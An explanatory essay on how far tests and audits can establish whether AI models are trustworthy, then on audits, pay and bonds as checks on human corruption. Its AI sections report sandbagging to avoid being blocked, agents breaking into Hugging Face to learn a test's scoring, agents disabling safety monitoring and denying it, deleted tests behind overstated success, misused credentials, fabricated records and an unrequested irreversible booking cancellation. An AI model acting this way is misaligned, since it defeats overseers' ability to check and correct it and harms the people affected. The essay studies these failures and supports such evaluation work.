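The best tests of AI systems can usually predict whether a new model will misbehave in a particular way more or less often than the last one. They are worse at predicting how often it will misbehave, and can overestimate or underestimate the rate. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI found that six models behaved better in real use than in a safety test. In the same year, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations during tests.

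### How judging a model differs from judging a person

A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same task, then change one detail for some of them to see whether their conduct changes. If a teacher could copy her financial adviser, she could offer one copy $3,000 and another $20,000, and compare what they did before trusting him with her savings. A developer can run 3,000 trials in a day, whereas an adviser might take his whole career to make 3,000 independent decisions. A developer can also record some of what happens inside the model.

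Copies of an AI model share the same faults, so they can all fail at once. If 100 clients each hire a different adviser, and one adviser in 100 is an opportunist, one client suffers on average. If all 100 clients instead use the same AI model, and it has a one in 100 chance of containing a fault that appears only when markets crash, the average harm is the same, but either no clients are harmed or all 100 are harmed in the same week.

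A model also has no fees, licence or reputation to lose. Its developer may retrain or withdraw it after an incident, but whether this restrains it depends on what it learned in training. Some models do take such consequences into account. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a test of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, in which the instructions said that a high score would block the model's release. The released version of o3 underperformed in 10.8 per cent of samples, apparently in part to avoid being blocked.

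### Tests compared with real use

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence: fixed sets of test tasks, monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for failures. Fixed tests make it easy to compare models, but Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned a model may reason about how the test will grade it.

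Testers can make a test more realistic by putting a new model into anonymised conversations from real use and counting how often it misbehaves. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a study published by OpenAI, compared this method with prompts written to be difficult. In 13 categories of behaviour, the rate changed by a factor of more than 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted seven. Random guessing would get six or seven right on average, and 12 or more only about once in 600 attempts.

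This method works best for common faults. If a model does something terrible once in a million replies, a simulation of 100,000 replies has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The method also can't include situations that earlier users never created.

A test can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether six models heed warnings during long tasks, then looked at comparable moments in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

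The likely reason is that the models often misunderstood the test. The results depended heavily on what a model's written reasoning identified as the purpose:

| What the model took the test to be about | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Heeding warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting malicious instructions (wrong) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

A model that expects someone to plant malicious instructions will presumably mistake a genuine warning for one and ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen checked this by varying what they told the models. Telling them that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the test's correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling them the wrong purpose lowered it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases match real ones only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

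The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) list a test called "Respecting Warnings", the same name as the test Hsu and Arnesen studied. A *system card* is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities, tests and risks.

Even a model that doesn't recognise a test may behave differently in use, because the test may resemble a different job from the one the model will do. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of an evaluator who asks a model to design and build a company's security. The evaluator learns little from this if the model will later have a different role in cybersecurity.

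Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying real use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of overstated success in about 2 per cent. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't convert. At that rate, a programmer who ran ten sessions a day would meet a severe case about once every five days. But researchers can collect this kind of evidence only after people have started relying on the model.

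### How often models recognise a test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in two main ways. They look for remarks about being tested in a model's *stated reasoning*, the text it produces while working towards an answer, or for signs of awareness in its internal activity. Figures from the two methods shouldn't be compared directly, and the tests differ too.

| Models and setting | Evidence | Share showing awareness |
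|---|---|---|
| o3 late in one stage of training, alignment tests (history) | Stated reasoning | 20.6% |
| Six models in the warnings test | Stated reasoning | 57.0–83.7% |
| The same six models in comparable real use | Stated reasoning | 4.6–23.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, behavioural audit | Internal activity | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, behavioural audit | Internal activity | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, behavioural audit | Internal activity | 36% |
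| Claude Mythos 5.2, behavioural audit | Internal activity | 43% |

The o3 figure rose from 2 per cent during the same stage of training, although OpenAI wasn't training the model on alignment tests at the time. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put the figure for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier Anthropic model, at 1 or 2 per cent. The problem has probably grown as models have become more capable. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

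The blogger cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* how Anthropic produced its figures. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that signs of the model recognising a test were connected to a definite choice it made. So 43 per cent is the share of transcripts in which awareness seems to have affected something the model did, and Mythos 5.2 may have recognised the test in other transcripts too.

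cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic doesn't report whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The choice might be a refusal to do something harmful, or it might be trivial. A reader therefore can't use the 43 per cent to correct the other test results.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether awareness of being tested changes how models behave. In 2025 Hobbhahn reported that removing evaluation awareness made models do more covert harm and that adding it made them do less, which suggests that ordinary tests had made the models look safer than they were. Hsu and Arnesen found no significant effect from announcing a test. In Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study, o3 reasoned more about oversight and reward over the course of training, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up about where it had started.

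These results are easier to reconcile if a model's behavior depends on the kind of test it treats a request as being. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* supports this with one openly available model, Qwen3-32B, which was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it treated the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than as a test of its limits.

Treating models' awareness of being tested as one quantity to remove would therefore be a mistake. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that this awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked. Removing instructions that encouraged models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated it, even in capable models. Such fixes may not last, though. OpenAI warns that a setting one generation of models accepts as real may look artificial to the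 next.

Santos-Grueiro, whose proof concerned what tests can identify, separates two causes of this dependence. Superficial features of a test may change how a model behaves, or the model may pursue different aims when nobody is testing it. Test results alone can't show which cause applies, but the difference matters greatly in deciding whether to trust the model.

### The incidents of 2026

Tests of AI systems can cause the harm they are meant to help prevent. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

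METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' conduct, reasoning and cooperation in the Hugging Face incident. In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Investigators rarely have such a full record of discussions between human burglars. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

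"Seemed primarily" is an appropriate level of confidence. The two motives would lead to much of the same behaviour, since an agent that wants a high score could use either the scoring method or the answers. The 700 agents also aren't 700 independent pieces of evidence, because they ran in the same test and messaged each other. However, about 500 agents didn't join, so a shared origin doesn't guarantee identical conduct.

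Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, point out that the largest real-world incidents of the year all involved agents that already had an adversarial task, such as a hacking test. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about what the same models would do when booking travel. *Trilemma* also cites an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people. These agents may have behaved badly because they thought they were in a test, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave well for that reason.

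Agents have also caused trouble during ordinary tasks. In August a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and the agent cancelled another member's booking. He hadn't asked for that, and the agent couldn't undo it. OpenAI describes a model that, during a replay of its internal work, tried without good reason to access other employees' computing resources.

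Tests have also stopped a release. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within what it had permission to do. This was probably a sensible use of the tests, but nobody can now check whether the model would have overstepped its permissions in public use, because the public never used it. Employers have the same difficulty in judging background checks, because they don't see how the applicants they rejected would have behaved in the job.

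### Audits with a known answer

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model may have missed something. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues looked for a way to measure this by training a model with a hidden objective and asking four teams, who didn't know the objective, to find it.

The objective was to get high scores from the scoring program that developers use in training, including by exploiting its mistakes. For example, the model learned that the program gave high scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. It also exploited mistakes that it had only read about and had never been rewarded for exploiting in training. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did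 not.

Suppose an audit finds a hidden objective three times in four and never raises a false alarm. If one model in ten has such an objective, a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has one from 10 per cent to 2.7 per cent. That would be useful evidence, but four teams are far too few to establish the success rate. Also, researchers choose the objectives they plant, and one that arises by accident could be easier or harder to find.

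In *AuditBench* (2026), Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Some tools that worked well on their own did little to help an automated auditor, so a good result for a tool doesn't guarantee a good audit.

Developers now run automated audits on their own models without knowing in advance what they will find. According to Infobae, OpenAI's auditing agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked them and fabricated records without telling the user. Because these audits search for failures, they can show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

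### Internal activity and stated reasoning

Researchers can train a *probe*, a simple program that looks for a particular pattern in a model's internal activity, such as one that appears when the model recognises a test. They can then strengthen or weaken the pattern, which is called *steering*, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the pattern probably helps cause that behaviour.

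Evidence from a model's internals can reveal things that its stated reasoning leaves out. *where we are on evaluation awareness* mentions a Mythos model that behaved as though it had recognised a test, though its reasoning showed no sign of this. But a pattern researchers have labelled "test" might also respond to exams or puzzles. A probe finds only what researchers thought to look for, and steering may change several things at once.

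A model's stated reasoning is easier to read, but it does not always accurately show how the model reached its answer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that familiar words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" had come to refer to whoever was supervising or grading the model. They had to read extensively by hand to notice this, and an automatic search for words like "test" could have missed it.

In another of their tests, the model was under pressure to falsify a log. Between a late stage of training and release, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 per cent of samples to 0.7 per cent, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had learned not to write its reasons down. Punishing a model for suspicious reasoning could make this harder to find out, because the model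 might learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour.

The stated reasoning of OpenAI's models also seems to be becoming less useful as evidence. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at keeping its reasoning from revealing its conduct. The new model was also more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz expects the reasoning to soon have little value in the cases that matter most, though he accepts that it can still expose some sabotage when people read it alongside the model's actions.

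### From the evidence to a risk rating

Developers use all this to judge whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" previously. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, not to a bad result for the new model.

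That is reasonable, because if tests of earlier models gave no warning of such behaviour, good results from similar tests should now count for less. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" and referred to the same general risk report from August. The company also found that the new model was as good as Mythos 5.1 at AI research, or slightly better, but still far from able to replace the company's own scientists. This limited ability reduces the harm the model could do if it had bad goals, though it isn't evidence that its goals are good.

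An outsider can't calculate a rating of "low" from the test scores, and the rating is not a probability. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz complains that such ratings ultimately depend on impressions, although he tentatively agrees with "low" for Mythos 5.2. He is less satisfied with a related judgement about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, because METR had just estimated the speed-up at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times.

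Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is examining a more explicit argument at OpenAI. Mowshowitz sets out its four claims in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions.
- Demanding tests do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

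The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth, because a lack of observed attempts would be less reassuring if a model could plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning. Outsiders can now examine some of this evidence. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will read raw stated reasoning for six weeks from early December 2026, but they are not allowed to publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally.

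### Do models have motives?

People disagree about whether words like "wanted" and "lied" describe anything real in a model. These words often help predict what a model will do, and it is hard to describe what 700 agents did at Hugging Face without them. But models learn from human writing, so a model can give a human-sounding reason whether or not that reason affected what it did.

Taraz and colleagues defined deception as a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false, whatever the intent. In their simulated office, AI agents assigned work on behalf of employees. Two agents learned from private messages that their employees refused to work with a colleague, Bob, because he had harassed them. Other agents then pressed these two agents to explain which tasks they wanted.

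Of the 135 agents running on openly available models that tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, such as being better suited to another task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, and they could have given up the preferred task or declined to explain. When agents had no instruction about confidentiality, 71 per cent revealed the real reason, compared with 1 per cent under a strict instruction.

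In their stated reasoning, the agents often acknowledged evidence against what they were about to claim, then concluded that the claim wasn't false. Cressey's embezzlers similarly described their theft as borrowing. But Taraz and colleagues treat such reasoning only as supporting evidence and don't claim to have found intentional lies. The agents were also protecting the employees they worked for, so they were deceiving colleagues, not betraying a principal.

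The cause of an incident may stay unknown even when it is clear what the agent did. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, October 2026) reported that agents had disabled safety monitoring during routine work, that one had denied doing so, and that the reason was still unknown. Agents broke rules many times in the 2026 incidents, and there is some evidence that they knew of those rules. There is much less evidence about what they were trying to achieve, so it is unclear whether the incidents count as betrayals. A company can take away an agent's access without settling that question, but it needs some idea of the cause to predict what the agent will do in a new situation, because correcting a misunderstood instruction won't help if the agent was pursuing a different goal.

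### Are well-behaved models more trustworthy than people?

Some people argue that the best models already deserve more trust than most humans. A model has no debts to hide and is as patient with the thousandth customer as with the first. Its developer can test it far more often than anyone could test an employee, and can partly inspect how it reaches its answers. Hsu and Arnesen's results partly support this view, since the models they studied were more careful in real use than their test scores implied.

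The main objection is that the same conduct can be different evidence when it comes from a model. A person who passes a law exam probably has many other abilities that a lawyer needs, because those abilities tend to go together in people, but they may not in a model. Developers also train models to behave in ways people approve of, so a model would probably be polite and reassuring whatever else it had learned. Its good manners therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes them weak evidence that it can be trusted.

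A model may behave well for a reason that isn't reassuring. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz quotes a Google model that decided against sabotage because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". If that reason really guided the choice, it might not restrain the model when such a paper was unlikely.

A long record on a narrow task, such as sorting invoices, can still be better evidence about a model than about a person, as long as the invoices and the model stay the same. Broader claims about models usually lack a comparison with people. Zhang found severe overstatement of success in about 2 per cent of programming sessions, but judging whether human programmers do better would require counting how often they overstate their success on the same tasks.

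## Do audits, pay and penalties reduce betrayal?

A principal who can't tell a loyal agent from an opportunist can still change what an opportunist stands to gain from betrayal. She can check his work more often, pay him enough that he fears losing the job, or punish him when she catches him. In the best field studies, audits reduced theft and corruption by 8 to 30 per cent, and they worked better when the people exposed faced consequences. The evidence for higher pay is weaker. In Ghana, the police collected more in bribes after the government doubled their salaries.

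### Village roads in Indonesia

Theft is hard to measure because thieves hide it. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) measured it by digging holes in roads. In 2003 and 2004, 608 villages in Java were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, typically with a grant of about $8,800. The officials in charge could bill for more rock than they used, or for labour that neighbours had done for free.

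Olken randomly chose areas where officials were told, before construction began, that government auditors would certainly inspect their project. Elsewhere the chance of an audit stayed at about 4 per cent. When the roads were finished, his engineers took core samples to estimate how much material they contained, and his surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. He compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. He also built several test roads to measure how much material is normally lost without theft.

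In villages with the usual small chance of an audit, 27.7 per cent of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages that expected an audit. The difference of 8.5 percentage points, or about 30 per cent of the original loss, narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and it shrinks to 4.8 points in one version of the analysis. When Olken included the culverts and retaining walls built with the roads, the effect was about nine points in every version. His summary of about eight points seems fair. The difference is more reliable than either percentage, because both percentages depend on his estimate of normal waste.

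The threat of an audit seems to have produced the result, since villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards. Differences in builders' skill don't explain it, because audited and unaudited roads were similar in features that depend on skill and cost little, such as how well the surface was compacted.

Surprisingly, officials who knew auditors were coming still couldn't account for nearly a fifth of the money. The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but these were mostly faults in the paperwork, such as missing receipts or oral bids from suppliers, which are suspicious but rarely prove theft. An opportunist cares about punishment, which was uncertain even when an audit was certain. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, so the main penalty was embarrassment when the auditors read their findings to a village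 meeting. Olken estimated that only about 6 per cent went missing under an audit where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose.

Some of the misconduct probably shifted from theft to hiring. Auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who had been given work. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have a paid job on it than in other villages, a large difference when only 30 per cent of households had one. This looks more like favouritism than an effort to hire people the officials trusted to work hard, because relatives of village officials were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken calls this evidence suggestive. The multitask model would also predict such a shift, since the audits made theft riskier but not favouritism in hiring.

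Olken also tested whether villagers could check the spending themselves. In some villages he distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to explain their spending. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but the total amount missing hardly changed. Less wage money disappeared, but losses of rock and gravel stayed the same. Labourers have a good reason to complain about unpaid wages, but no single villager gains much by measuring the gravel. Anonymous comment forms reduced losses only when schools handed them out, because village officials could otherwise steer the forms to their supporters.

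In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment and found that villagers' participation had a large effect where no audit was planned, but none where one was. They argue that people make less effort to watch officials when they believe a competent auditor is doing it for them. If so, a principal who adds a second check may get less protection than she expects, because the people doing the first check relax.

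### Random audits in Brazil

The Indonesian officials knew that an audit was coming. Brazil's audit lottery, also used in the comparison of first- and second-term mayors, can show whether an audit still has an effect years after the auditors leave, because it picked some municipalities more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared these municipalities with ones being audited for the first time. Past audits had reduced corruption by 8 per cent and raised the chance of later legal action by 20 per cent.

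In an earlier version of their paper, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) separate corruption from mismanagement, such as storing medicines badly or leaving forms incomplete. A past audit reduced the number of corrupt acts by 7.9 per cent but had no detectable effect on mismanagement. That makes sense if audits work by frightening people, because officials don't choose to make careless mistakes.

The audits don't seem to have pushed corruption into neighbouring towns. Each additional audited neighbour reduced a municipality's own corruption by 7.5 per cent if it had an AM radio station and by 10.4 per cent if it had local television. There was no such effect without local media, presumably because mayors didn't hear what had happened nearby. According to a local activist's blog, when the radio announced that police had arrested the mayor of Satubinha for diverting public money, a neighbouring mayor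 left town in a small aeroplane. The towns in the comparison group had also heard about audits elsewhere, so the 8 per cent estimate probably understates the programme's effect.

Avis and colleagues used a model to estimate why corruption fell. They attributed 72 per cent of the fall to mayors' fear of legal penalties, and less to voters' ability to remove corrupt mayors. In the same model, making legal penalties 10 per cent more severe reduces corruption by nearly 10 per cent. These figures are less reliable than the 8 per cent estimate, which comes from a lottery, because they depend on assumptions about how mayors think.

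Mayors might also have learnt to hide corruption better. Avis and colleagues tested for this and found no support for it, but it is hard to rule out when corruption is measured only by what auditors find. Olken's study is stronger here because it measured the materials in the roads, which are harder to fake than receipts.

Another Brazilian experiment, by Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig, tested the threat alone. In May 2009 the government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. As Avis and colleagues report, this raised the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and reduced the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20 per cent. A principal may therefore get much of the benefit from a moderate chance of an audit, if the agent knows about it. It also helps if the agent can't predict the date. In Puerto Rico, audit reports published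 just before an election reduced corruption for a while, but the improvement had faded by later rounds of audits.

### When the auditor is also an agent

An auditor is also an agent, and can gain by reporting what the audited firm wants to hear. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500), which was usually less than the required measurements cost to take, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them.

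Auditors, factories and the regulator all told researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, despite rules that looked strict. An auditor caught cheating could lose its licence, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 233 joined the new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds and publishes evaluations of development programmes. The new system made four changes:

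- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, high enough to cover the real cost of the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The table compares the auditors' reports with the independent measurements near the end of the second year. The percentages are approximate because they combine several of the study's estimates.

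| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the legal limit, according to independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays the auditor | 85% | 56% |
| New system | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, about 29 per cent of readings were falsely reported as legal, many of them just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. In response, the factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the largest violations.

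Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading under the new one. The same auditors were therefore more or less honest depending on who chose and paid them. A factory owner who judged an auditor from either set of reports would have learnt more about the auditor's incentives than about their character.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, so the payments probably helped, but the researchers didn't randomize their timing. Some of the changes would also make little sense alone. For example, a fixed fee doesn't stop a factory from seeking a lenient auditor if it can still choose which one to hire.

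The teacher has the same problem if she pays a second adviser $500 to review her portfolio and her first adviser recommended him, because the second adviser may hope for more recommendations. She would do better to find a reviewer herself and tell him she won't move her account to him whatever he concludes, since a reviewer who hopes to win the account has a reason to find fault.

### Higher pay and forfeited bonds

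Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) that paying officials above the going rate can deter corruption, because they would lose the premium if dismissed. Economists call pay raised for this kind of reason an *efficiency wage*.

Suppose a hospital's purchasing officer can make $10,000 by accepting a kickback, and would lose his job if the hospital found out. Rearranging the condition for keeping faith gives the smallest yearly premium that would deter an opportunist:

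premium = *T*(1 − *δ*)/(*δp*)

Here *T* is the temptation, *δ* is the weight he puts on next year and *p* is the chance of exposure. If *δ* is 0.9, the results are:

| Chance of exposure | Premium needed each year |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1,111 |
| 50% | $2,222 |
| 5% | $22,222 |
| 0% | no premium is enough |

Higher pay therefore reduces betrayal only if someone monitors the work. A hospital that rarely checks its purchases would need to pay a very large wage premium, and one that never checks them would be wasting its money.

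The hospital could instead ask the officer for a bond, a deposit that he forfeits if caught taking a kickback. With an even chance of exposure, a deposit of about $22,000 would deter him as effectively as a premium of $2,222 a year. Becker and Stigler combined the two ideas. The official would pay an entrance fee when he joined, receive roughly the interest on it as extra salary, and get a pension of about the same value as the fee if he retired with a clean record. The pension also helps with the last-period problem, because an official about to leave still has something to lose.

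Few purchasing officers have $22,000 to spare for a bond, and those who do aren't necessarily the best candidates. The employer might also be tempted to accuse an honest officer of theft to keep the deposit, so someone independent would have to decide whether he had broken the rules.

A crackdown on corruption in the public hospitals of Buenos Aires in 1996 and 1997 allows a rough test of the theory. In *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) tracked the prices hospitals paid for basic supplies that hardly vary in quality, so a high price was a sign of corruption or waste. Prices fell by 15 per cent in the first nine months, then rose but stayed 10 per cent below their original level.

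Higher wages made no difference in the first months, when officials could expect the closest scrutiny. Later, when scrutiny was moderate, higher wages were associated with lower prices. This fits the table, because when exposure is nearly certain, even an ordinary salary is worth protecting, so extra pay adds little incentive. But wages were not assigned at random, and better-paid purchasing officers may have differed in other ways, such as experience.

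In 2010 Ghana's government doubled police salaries, partly to reduce the bribes officers demanded at roadblocks. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?* (2015), Jeremy Foltz and Kweku Opoku-Agyemang used records of more than 2,100 lorry journeys in West Africa, covering about 45,000 occasions when an official could have asked for money. They compared Ghana's police with its customs officers and with officials in neighbouring countries, whose pay had not changed in the same way. After the pay rise, Ghana's police put more effort into collecting bribes, and drivers paid them more in total.

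If officers ran little risk of dismissal, the theory explains why higher pay didn't stop them, but not why they took more. One guess is that relatives and senior officers expected a larger share from someone with a larger salary. The study compares one country's police with other groups, so something else that changed in Ghana at the time could also have contributed. The result is still a strong reason not to raise pay without also raising the chance of getting caught.

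### Does control destroy goodwill?

Some people work honestly because they feel trusted, and may resent an employer who watches them. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this idea in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their game, an agent had 120 points and could give any number of them to a principal, who received double the amount given. The principal could leave the choice to the agent or require a minimum. A selfish agent would give nothing if left free and the exact minimum if controlled, so the principal would always receive more from such an agent by requiring a minimum.

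Agents said in advance what they would give in each case. Their average choices were:

| Minimum the principal could require | Given when trusted | Given when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Principals received fewer points on average when they required a minimum of 5 or 10 than when they left the agent free. With a minimum of 20, the difference was too small to be meaningful, because the extra points from selfish agents roughly made up for what the others held back. Most principals seem to have expected this. About three-quarters of them left the agent free when they could require only 5 points, but only about half did when they could require 20.

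Control can reduce the average gift. Suppose half of all agents would give nothing and half would give 40 if trusted, so the average is 20. A minimum of 10 raises the selfish half to 10, but if the others feel insulted and cut their gift to 25, the average falls to 17.5. The principal loses even though control worked on the agents she was worried about. If nine in ten agents were selfish, the same minimum would raise the average from 4 to 11.5. Whether control helps the principal depends on how many agents are selfish and how much the others resent it.

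In *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner later repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants. Agents again resented being controlled and held something back, but usually not enough to make control significantly worse than trust.

The game also differs from most jobs. A minimum of 5 points out of 120 signals distrust while preventing little harm, whereas the Indonesian audits put real money at risk. Those audits reduced theft on average, so the threat did more good than any resentment did harm. It seems to matter who imposes the control. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, agents gave more when the experimenters set the minimum than when the principal chose to set it. The teacher will probably cause less offence if she has every adviser's work reviewed once a year than if she announces a review after an argument.

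### Who applies for the job

Audits and pay also affect who wants the job in the first place. To study this, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked 669 university students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers (*Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, 2017). Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but an honest total averages 147, and only about one honest student in 100 would get more than 173. About a third of the students reported totals above 173.

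Students who appeared to cheat were more likely to want a government job. Hanna and Wang gave the same task to government nurses, and those who reported higher totals were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work, so the task seems to measure something that matters outside the laboratory. Choosing the most able applicants wouldn't have helped, because they were no more honest than the others.

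*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), by Sebastian Barfort, Nikolaj Harmon and colleagues, found the opposite pattern in Denmark. Students who were more honest in a dice game were more likely to want to work for the state. The dishonest ones cared more about money and preferred better-paid jobs in private firms.

The two results fit together if people choose jobs partly for what they can get out of them. People willing to take bribes are then drawn to government jobs where bribery is common, and to other work where it is rare. This can keep a corrupt office corrupt, or an honest one honest, even as old staff retire. However, both studies measured what students wanted, and many of them will have ended up in other jobs.

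Barfort and colleagues concluded that raising public salaries in Denmark would attract more dishonest applicants, because low pay helps keep them away. But in *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi studied a recruitment drive in Mexico that randomly assigned different salaries to different places, and found that higher pay attracted more able applicants who were no less motivated by public service. They didn't measure whether these applicants would cheat. An employer who raises pay should probably watch new recruits more closely for a while, rather than assume that higher pay ensures honesty.

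### Insiders who report

Even good auditors see only part of what happens in an organisation, while colleagues see much more. In ACFE's 2026 report, tips uncovered 43 per cent of the frauds, compared with 15 per cent for internal audit and 13 per cent for managers reviewing the work. Employees provided 55 per cent of the tips, and most of the rest came from customers and suppliers. Employee tips therefore uncovered roughly a quarter of all the cases. External auditors discovered only a few per cent, although 83 per cent of the organisations had their accounts audited externally.

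Tips may expose some kinds of fraud better than others. External audits may also deter fraud, an effect not counted here.

Organisations with a formal way of reporting fraud, such as a hotline or an online form, had a median loss of $100,000 and took 11 months to discover the fraud. Those without one had a median loss of $150,000 and took 17 months. Surprise audits were associated with losses about 50 per cent lower and frauds about 50 per cent shorter, yet fewer than half of the organisations used them. Better management in general may partly explain both differences, since a firm that sets up a hotline probably does other sensible things too.

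When insiders didn't use a formal channel, they most often told their direct supervisor first (32 per cent of such cases). This is risky because managers commit many of the frauds themselves, and an employee who unknowingly reports a fraud to the person committing it gives that person time to destroy the evidence. A reporting system should therefore offer at least one route that bypasses the employee's own manager.

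Colleagues may regard a person who reports wrongdoing as a traitor. In experiments described in *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff* (2013), Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young found that people who had just written about the importance of fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing than people who had written about loyalty. Whether reporting is disloyal depends on whom the loyalty is owed to. An accountant who reports her manager for stealing from the firm lets him down but stays loyal to the firm, which is her principal. Her position is harder if the firm itself is cheating its customers, because she then has to break an expectation of her employer's. But she usually does so for the customers' sake and suffers for it herself, whereas betrayal serves the agent's own ends.

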